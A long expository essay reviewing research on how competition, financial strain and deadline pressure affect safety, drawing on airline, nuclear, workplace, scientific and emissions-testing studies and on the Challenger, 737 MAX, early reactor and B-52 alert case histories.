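The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts can telephone a pilot for details, then remove names before they share the report. The regulator agreed not to penalise people for most unintentional violations if they reported them within ten days, though this does not cover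 crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports. The system sends out alerts and a newsletter so that they can see how their reports were used.

The reports have helped people find hazards, but they cannot show how common a hazard is, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to write them. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore analysed accidents and incidents both together and separately.

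Accident rates fell after the reporting system opened, but they had already been falling. Haunschild and Sullivan list the rates of eleven large airlines back to the 1950s. On average, these airlines had about 26 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, 9 in 1971–75 and 4 in 1981–86. In the same years, airlines were introducing better training and equipment, including alarms that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Every American airline could use the reporting system from the start, so there was no group without it for comparison.

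After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. They knew that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The institute collects reports of unusual events and sends the lessons to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, also inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the other utilities hear them, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. A utility that runs a plant badly therefore faces embarrassment and higher premiums before an accident happens.

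American reactors had several unplanned automatic shutdowns each per year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Shutdowns are a common kind of event, and their decline may partly reflect the many rules the federal regulator rewrote after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience with new plants. The evidence on costly accidents is less encouraging. Hofert and Wüthrich's estimated rate of such accidents for the Americas and Africa after 1988, where most of the reactors were American, was more than three times as high as for Western Europe, although fuller reporting may explain part of the difference. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years.

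In theory, sharing reports should prevent disasters. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) points to many disasters that happened after organisations ignored earlier incidents. But a list of disasters leaves out the organisations that ignored similar incidents and were lucky, so it cannot show how much reporting incidents and acting on them reduces the risk. Nuclear utilities also had unusually good conditions for sharing, because in 1979 most were regulated local monopolies and would not lose customers to another utility by helping it avoid a mistake.

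## Industry records: competition, financial strain and safety

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities, which had been regulated local monopolies, sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to run the reactors better. Americans had a similar debate about airlines after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes.

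Researchers have to separate three pressures that often occur together. Rivalry is the risk of losing customers or credit to a competitor. Financial strain is a shortage of money to spend on safety, and deadline pressure is the need to finish by a fixed date. A monopoly can be short of money, a rich firm can have rivals, and a government office with neither problem can still have a deadline.

### Airlines with falling profits

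An airline that postpones maintenance or shortens crew training saves money immediately, but any accident this causes may not happen for years, if at all. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) asked whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. Using the records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, she controlled for flight length, experience, routes and industry-wide changes.

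Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, had an accident rate about 7.4 percent lower the following year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Good management, rather than money, might explain why more profitable airlines are safer. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. But a change of managers could still affect both at the same airline.

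The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose's estimates imply that a five-point fall in margin would raise their accident rate by 11 to 15 percent, but she found no clear effect at the largest airlines. Her sample included too few accidents to be sure of this difference, so she also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

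Later research complicates this result. BYU describes a study in which Madsen, who also studied rockets and coal mines, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were well above or well below their recent level. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Financial strain alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have made the airlines furthest below their goals the most dangerous. One possible explanation is that managers cut corners when a small saving would be enough to reach the goal, and have less reason to when the goal is out of reach or already secure.

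### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Workplace accidents are much more common than air crashes, so researchers have more data on them. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 American workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, which was possible for 7,918 of them. When the parent company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, a typical difference, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher.

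A company's future debt did not predict its present injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. But a company's cash holdings were not linked to injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table gives the effect they estimated for a typical difference in cash flow.

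| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax holiday in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer | The companies may have differed in ways the data do not show |
| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with large debts falling due, which lost cash | 11.9% more | Injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis |
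| Rises in the oil price between 2002 and 2009 | Oil companies that also owned other businesses, which gained cash | 8.4% fewer in the other businesses | Only 150 workplaces and 19 companies |

Each comparison is open to doubt, but the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. The direction of the effect is more certain than the percentages, because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each company had gained or lost.

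Lenders can also put companies under financial strain. A company that breaks a covenant, which is a loan condition such as a limit on further borrowing, gives its lenders more power over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace injuries and illnesses rose after such breaches, and attributed the rise to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Companies that break covenants are usually in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of that trouble from the lenders' influence.

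More money does not always make a workplace safer. When the price of metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but every hour lost to repairs or training also becomes more expensive. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared the two effects in American mines using changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can do little to influence. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose. Injuries fell when a price change brought in cash without making extra production more valuable.

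Financial strain is therefore dangerous, but so is the chance to earn a lot by hurrying. A well-funded competitor in a technology race may still resemble a mine in a price boom, because it loses more from each day of delay when the prize is larger. More funding would remove the financial strain but not the incentive to hurry.

### Scientists racing to publish first

Rivalry is harder to measure than profit or debt, since researchers seldom know who is competing with whom. Structural biology is an exception because scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins deposit their results in a public database, which records when each team worked and how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used 20,434 of these structures to test whether scientists do worse work when they fear that another team will publish first.

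Because the researchers could not directly observe how much competition a team expected, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from. About 10 percent of the structures near the top of this ranking ended up in a race between teams, compared with about 6 percent of those near the bottom. Scientists finished the high-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-ranked ones, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

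Hill and Stein tested whether the quality of structures was lower for important proteins because those proteins are harder to study. Allowing for each protein's size and complexity shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth. They also examined publicly funded groups whose task was to fill gaps in the database, and who published papers on only 19 percent of their structures. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as steeply as the proteins became more important, but it fell less steeply. The comparison is imperfect because the groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins.

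Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour, but random assignment means the project's difficulty cannot explain the difference.

Losing such a race is unpleasant but seldom ruinous. *Scooped!* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the losing team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. Scientists hurried even though the winner did not take everything. Later teams repeated the experiments and eventually restored most of the quality lost in the rushed protein structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Repeating the work more carefully cannot repair the damage from an accident such as an explosion.

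### Garages that pass dirty cars

Scientists who use a protein structure want it to be accurate, but car owners want their cars to pass an emissions test even if the exhaust harms other people. In New York, private garages carry out the tests at a price fixed by the state and earn most of their money from later repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

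In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7 percent of cars fail, so for each extra competitor, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

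Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages in crowded areas had higher pass rates because they received cleaner cars or learned tricks from their neighbours, rather than because they competed for customers. They looked at 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university. These sites had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other sites were nearby. The effect of competition was also larger for older models, whose tests were easier to cheat. They inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly, but few other explanations would fit both results.

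Garages that had opened within the past year responded most strongly to competition. They had few regular customers and a poor chance of survival, so the effects of competition and financial strain on them are hard to separate. They also could not attract customers by charging less. Where garages can set their own prices, a new one might offer a discount instead of an illegal pass.

Competition may also lead car makers to cheat on emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions on the road with legal standards. Cheating was more common where competition was fiercer, measured partly by the number of similar models available to buyers. Car makers choose which markets to enter, so the result may partly reflect the kinds of company that sell popular models.

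### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A drug regulator may face deadlines even though it has no rival and does not go bankrupt. In 1992 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to review drugs more quickly in return for fees from drug companies. Since 1997 it has had ten months to review a standard application and six for an urgent one. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used approval times from 1950 to 2004 to test whether these deadlines affected safety.

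A first analysis, published in March 2008, compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline set by Congress with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 percent later had safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA disputed the approval dates. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready.

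According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind printed on a drug's packaging, but said the FDA had missed many too. In his revised analysis, 5 percent of the 226 drugs approved at other times had problems, and drugs approved near a deadline still did worse. That 5 percent is only about 11 drugs, so four or five missed warnings can change the result considerably.

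Even with perfect data, the comparison could not establish whether deadlines made the drugs less safe. Officials may use all the available time when a drug's evidence is doubtful, so the drugs approved at the last moment may have been riskier from the start. An extra month might or might not have allowed officials to find the problem. The study is therefore only suggestive evidence that deadlines reduce safety. It is weaker than the evidence on protein research, where Hill and Stein could compare scientists who had different reasons to hurry.

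### Airlines and reactors after deregulation

Before 1978, American airlines could not compete freely on fares, so they competed on service. In a review of the debate, Rose explains that many people suspected the limits on fare competition had kept flying safe, and feared that without them airlines would cut spending that passengers could not see.

The prediction that safety at the large airlines would decline markedly after deregulation was wrong. Rose's records from 1957 to 1986 show no jump in the accident rate. However, she compared the same industry before and after the change, with no group of airlines that stayed regulated, so improvements in aircraft and air traffic control over the same period could have hidden a small harm. Rose also left out commuter airlines, so she could not tell whether passengers who moved to them from larger carriers became less safe.

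Rose's two findings are compatible. Weak profits could have made particular airlines more dangerous without raising the accident rate for the whole industry. Deregulation did not necessarily make every airline less profitable, and the government kept enforcing safety rules after it stopped controlling fares.

The sales of reactors allowed a better comparison because many reactors stayed with regulated utilities. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This removes constant differences between the two groups, such as the age of their designs, and changes that affected every reactor. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors generated more electricity. She put the conclusion more cautiously in *Despite previous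 worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), writing that safety had not declined and might have improved.

The main threat to this result is that the two groups might have developed differently even if no reactors had been sold. Utilities might have sold, or buyers might have chosen, reactors that were about to improve anyway. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised further objections in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), which re-examined the records of unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they regarded as errors in data and method, the improvement became much smaller and less certain, and it was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responded to their criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition had made it worse.

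### Why profit can protect safety

Hausman argued that the new owners had a strong commercial reason to avoid safety incidents. For example, if a reactor earns $1 million a day from electricity sales, better maintenance that prevents one five-day unplanned shutdown every two years is worth $2.5 million a year to the owner, who will gladly pay $1 million for it. Under the old rules, a utility's income depended mostly on how much it had invested and very little on how well it ran the plant, so the same maintenance would have earned it less.

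Airlines can have similar reasons to be careful. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have an interest in punishing an unsafe airline, by buying fewer tickets, demanding higher wages or charging higher premiums. They can do so only if they know which airlines are unsafe. An airline that quietly trains its crews less may keep its reputation until it has an accident.

A firm that needs money now may neglect safety even when safety is clearly rewarded, because the benefits arrive slowly while wages and interest are due every month. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical rise in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in its value the next year, and they estimated that each injury cost the company roughly $99,000. They warned that poor management might cause both the injuries and the fall in value. If the estimate is roughly right, many precautions would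 pay for themselves, yet companies with heavy debts still had more injuries.

The reward also depends on how much of the damage falls on the owner. Suppose another precaution at the reactor would halve the yearly chance of a meltdown, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a meltdown would cost the owner a $2 billion plant, the precaution is worth $100,000 a year to the owner. If it would cost society $200 billion in total, the precaution is worth $10 million a year to society. An owner that considers only its own losses will pay at most $100,000 a year for the precaution, and competition gives it no reason to pay more.

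### When competition lowers safety

The results differ mainly because competitors are rewarded for different things. Competition lowers safety when customers want the unsafe product, as New York's car owners did, or cannot recognise it before they buy. It also lowers safety when arriving first brings a reward that careful work does not, as in protein research. Both problems are worse when firms are under financial strain or when immediate production is highly valuable. Competition is more likely to improve safety when a fault quickly stops the firm from earning money, and when inspectors hold every competitor to a minimum standard.

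The conditions that make competition dangerous apply more often to rare disasters than to common injuries, because customers cannot see a disaster coming and the owner may bear little of the damage. The incentive that reduced reactor shutdowns may even make such disasters more likely. A shutdown is sometimes the right response to a fault, but an owner who would lose $1 million a day has a reason to keep the reactor running while engineers investigate.

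Researchers also cannot assume that a practice which reduces small harms reduces large ones. A factory short of money may cut spending on both handrails and the pressure valves that prevent an explosion. Injuries are then a useful warning of the larger danger. But the factory may keep the handrails, because falls are frequent and expensive, and neglect the valves, because nobody will notice for twenty years. Its injury rate would then improve while the chance of an explosion rose.

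Disasters are too rare to provide the direct evidence that would settle the matter. The airlines Rose studied averaged about one fatal accident every six years, and about eight accidents of all kinds for each fatal one. To measure the effect of profit on fatal accidents as precisely as on all accidents, she would have needed roughly eight times as many years of records. The problem is worse for reactors. Suppose that selling 48 reactors had doubled their rate of costly accidents from the 0.003 per reactor per year that Wheatley and colleagues estimated. The expected number over ten years would have risen from 1.4 to 2.9. Even then, there would have been a more than one in five chance of seeing at most one such accident, which would have made the sales look harmless.

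## Accident investigations: four cases of warnings and pressure to deploy

When an industry has had too few disasters for statistical analysis, people can still study one of them closely. A public inquiry may spend months on a single accident, and historians may spend years. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from so little experience.

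One way an airline can learn more from a single crash is to find out what the pilots, mechanics and schedulers each saw and did, which gives it hundreds of observations instead of one. It can also study flights that almost ended the same way, and ask whether the crew that crashed would have survived in better weather.

March and colleagues saw a conflict between agreeing on a lesson and getting it right. An organisation can act only if its members broadly agree on what happened, but they may agree on something false. If everyone at a factory blames a careless operator for a fire caused by a faulty valve, managers will retrain the operators and leave the valve in place. Near misses raise the same problem, because people can take them as warnings or as reassurance.

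How people interpret a rare event depends partly on what they already believe. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* argues that people are unlikely to learn from such an event if they think they have nothing to learn. The people who ran the space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX, the first large American reactors and the nuclear bomber force all had some evidence of danger before the accidents, but they also had reasons to hurry.

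### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load. Its designers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the unchanged design unacceptable. Memos in 1978 and 1979 repeated the objection, and the Commission found no reply to either.

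The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 53 thousandths of an inch into one. More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol then calculated that erosion could not exceed 90 thousandths, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 95 thousandths missing would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent and kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in another joint, at the nozzle, lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, but the backup ring held. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal rule that a problem must be dealt with before the next flight, but the manager who imposed it then waived it for six flights in a row.

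One of the safety checks probably made the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to test the seals, and the air could leave holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent. Both NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection, but they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

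Cold was the other danger. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely but that the condition, while "not desirable," was "acceptable." Marshall cut an 18-page analysis to one page for NASA headquarters that did not mention temperature. In tests later that year, a ring squeezed at 50°F had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes.

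On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. The discussion of earlier flights covered only those with damaged O-rings, which had launched at a wide range of temperatures. The Commission added the flights without damage and saw a different pattern. The first column below gives the Commission's count for the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed. The second column, which comes from the Commission's list of flights, leaves out flights from before NASA raised the test pressure on those joints.

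| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage, all flights | Flights with damage, after the test pressure rose |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 20 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. All four took place after the test pressure rose, which might also explain the damage, but the chance is still only about 1 in 90 if we count only flights after that increase. Managers could have made this comparison that night with records they already had. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C), far below anything in those records.

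The officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the discussion the night before the launch.

NASA had promised Congress and its customers that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which it could do only by flying often. The nine flights in 1985 strained NASA's staff and its stock of spare parts, yet it planned 15 for 1986 and 24 a year by 1990. The Commission found that some workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle less than five minutes before its planned launch. Satellite owners could also take their business to the European Ariane rocket. The Commission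 said only that commitments to customers may sometimes have obscured engineering concerns, and its evidence shows pressure from deadlines more clearly than fear of a particular rival.

### Whether the managers gambled

The Commission's account suggests that managers knew of a hazard and failed to act. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years with NASA's documents, argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules and had believed the joint was safe. She called the process that led them to this belief the normalisation of deviance, in which people meet something their design did not allow for, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next case against it. Once a little erosion was normal, somewhat more was only a small departure. Damaged flights alternated with clean ones, so the warnings seldom looked urgent at the time.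 Some of the engineers who objected the night before the launch had agreed to earlier flights with damaged rings.

If senior officials lacked information, the remedy was for NASA to pass bad news upwards. But if Vaughan was right, this would not have been enough, because officials would have judged the news by the same shifting standard. A briefing in August 1985 supports her view. Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion but advised that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The Commission itself concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch.

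Starbuck and Milliken's *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) focuses more on how success changes an organisation. Each safe flight makes managers more confident, so they cut precautions that now look excessive. Some cutting is sensible, because keeping every unnecessary check would waste a great deal of money, but nobody can tell which checks were necessary until something breaks.

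The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss could not justify much confidence. By the rule of three, they show only that the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight was probably below 1 in 8. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that NASA managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000 and working engineers at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 percent, so the flights were little help in deciding which estimate was right.

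NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the joint, added heaters and set up a new safety office. The government moved most commercial satellites to other rockets. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* includes the Commission's demand that the flight rate match the agency's resources, and an assessment published by the National Academies put the sustainable rate at eight to ten flights a year with the three remaining shuttles. The new joint did not fail again, but NASA had learned less about how it judged risk than about the O-rings. It came to accept damage from foam much as it had accepted O-ring erosion, and in 2003 foam destroyed Columbia.

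### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737. That December its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that used about 15 percent less fuel, and airlines ordered hundreds within months. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up the new design and put larger engines on the 737 instead. This was quicker, and airlines would not have to spend much on retraining pilots.

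The new engines on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described a warning from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after the software acted at the wrong time. He judged that the result could have been catastrophic. Boeing's later safety analysis assumed that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason not to draw attention to the software.

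The first crash followed a near miss the day before. On 28 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Their report to the mechanics left out some of the most important facts, including that they had switched off the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

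The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop an aircraft from pushing its own nose down. In December, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The agency considered the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing would take to prepare the change, so it let the aircraft keep flying.

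This reasoning can be sound, since a fault that causes a crash once in several years may well do no harm in the next few months, and grounding an aircraft also has drawbacks. But it depends on the estimate of how often crashes will happen. The analysts assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one in every 9,600 aircraft-years. The roughly 300 aircraft then in service flew only about 110 aircraft-years before the second crash, so on these figures the chance of a crash in that time was about 1 percent.

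On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The airlines may have been very unlucky, but the analysts' estimate of the crash risk was probably far too low. The first crash had already given reason to doubt it. One crash is a poor basis for calculating a rate, but the whole fleet had flown perhaps 150 aircraft-years by then, and under the analysts' estimate even one crash that early was surprising.

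The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it is triggered, and pilots now train for its failure in a simulator. Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. As at NASA, fixing the fault that caused the disaster did not show that the organisation had become careful in general.

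Competition explains why Boeing chose an old design and avoided extra pilot training. It is less clear that competition explains the decision to keep the plane flying after the first crash, because the FAA, which had no competitors, made the same decision. However, the FAA depended on Boeing for much of its technical information, and Boeing had thousands of orders to deliver.

### Reactors larger than any in use

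Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian described America's first large nuclear plants in *Light Water* (1978). In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric, which agreed to deliver it complete at a fixed price. Westinghouse, its main competitor, made similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts but persuaded utilities that nuclear power was becoming cheaper than coal. In 1966 and 1967 utilities ordered about 50 reactors, many designed to produce 800 megawatts or more. The largest commercial reactors then running in the country produced less than 300.

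Bupp and Derian found that buyers and sellers had reassured each other without much evidence. Manufacturers pointed to the orders as proof that their plants were economical, and utilities placed orders partly because others had. Government analysts repeated the manufacturers' estimates, which utilities then took as independent confirmation. Nobody knew what a large plant would cost because nobody had finished one. Utilities learned little about cost even from the first fixed-price plants, since the manufacturers paid for the overruns.

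In 1965, scientists working for the Atomic Energy Commission calculated that an accident at a large reactor could do far more harm than an earlier study had suggested, but the agency did not publish the result. The following year, its advisers worried that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through the containment building, so regulators came to rely on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, when dozens of plants were already under construction, most of the emergency water escaped before it reached the core. The tests used a crude model and did not prove that real systems would fail.

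General Electric and Westinghouse each feared that the other would capture the market, and both wanted to establish nuclear power before coal became cheaper. Electricity use was doubling about every ten years, so utilities expected to need the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

The speed of ordering mattered because reactors took a long time to build. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in December 1969, utilities had ordered roughly 80 other reactors, so they had placed those orders before they could learn from running it commercially. Learning by doing works only if people leave time between first using a technology and committing to more of it.

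Regulators demanded changes based on these lessons while the plants were half built, which added to the cost of projects already well over budget. In 1974 Congress took regulation away from the agency that also promoted nuclear power. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors. The second reactor at Three Mile Island, which dated from the ordering boom, melted down in 1979 after three months of commercial operation.

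This case is weaker evidence about accidents than the loss of Challenger, because most of the damage was financial and Bupp and Derian were writing mainly about cost. Wildavsky might have replied that the gamble largely succeeded, since the surviving plants have produced about a fifth of the country's electricity for decades and the one meltdown released little radiation. But utilities could not have known this when they placed their orders, and a safer or cheaper design might have emerged if they had waited to see how the first plants performed.

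### Bombers on airborne alert

In the early 1960s American commanders feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. The air force's Strategic Air Command therefore kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. The pressure was military rather than commercial, but the reasoning resembled that in race models where each side acts early because it fears the other will strike first.

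In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell to the ground. One bomb went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government weapons engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented it from exploding.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy spent nearly 12 weeks searching the sea for another. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to end flights by bombers carrying nuclear weapons, since the United States now had many missiles in silos and submarines that could survive an attack. Military leaders objected, and the two sides compromised on four aircraft a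 day.

Two years later a crewman on a B-52 over Greenland put foam cushions near a heating vent, and they caught fire. The aircraft crashed on sea ice a few miles from the American base at Thule, killing one man. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and contaminated the ice. The US government then stopped keeping nuclear weapons in the air.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a collection of nuclear near misses, covers these flights. The bomber near Thule had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or just a broken cable. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base, or one of its bombs had exploded there, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft. They might well have concluded that an attack had begun. The flight was a precaution against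 false alarms but could have caused one, and Sagan found no evidence that the planners had considered this.

Sagan gave several reasons why military organisations learned little from such events. They could treat every accident without a nuclear explosion as proof that the safety devices worked. Officers who reported mistakes risked their careers, so reports often left out embarrassing facts or blamed a junior person. Secrecy hid each unit's accidents from other units and from outsiders who might have asked harder questions. Commanders also believed strongly in the mission, so they were slow to accept that the mission itself was the hazard.

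The defence department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is some evidence that the safety devices work, but it shows only that the chance of an explosion in each accident is probably below about 1 in 11, by the rule of three.

After Thule, the military ended the practice that had caused the crashes but was slow to deal with other ways a fire could reach a weapon. It kept bombers on the ground loaded with nuclear weapons and ready for take-off until 1991. In September 1980 one of them caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons on board. Engineers had been asking for safer weapons since the 1970s, but the air force kept the missiles that worried them most on its alert bombers until 1990.

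### Drift towards the safety boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a way to compare such histories in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both habits move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

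People notice high bills and tired staff every week, but they may not know how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen thought extra layers of protection can make the danger even harder to see. A nurse who stops double-checking doses does no harm as long as the pharmacist checks them. But the pharmacist may have stopped too, because the nurse usually catches mistakes. To each of them, the shortcut has always looked safe, but its safety depends on what the other is doing. A contingent failure can develop this way without anyone deciding to take a large risk.

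Challenger fits the model best. Tight budgets and a crowded timetable encouraged small concessions, and NASA accepted a little more damage each time. The boundary also moved by chance, because a joint that tolerated erosion at 70°F could fail at 31°F. A cold night therefore brought the accident closer without any further change in NASA's behaviour.

The 737 MAX partly fits the pattern of drift. Boeing at first gave MCAS only a small amount of control over the tail. In 2016 the company extended it to more flight conditions and let it move the tail about four times as far each time, without fully repeating its safety analysis. The decision to keep flying after the first crash was different, because the aircraft was already unsafe and regulators had to judge whether a reminder to pilots would make it safe again.

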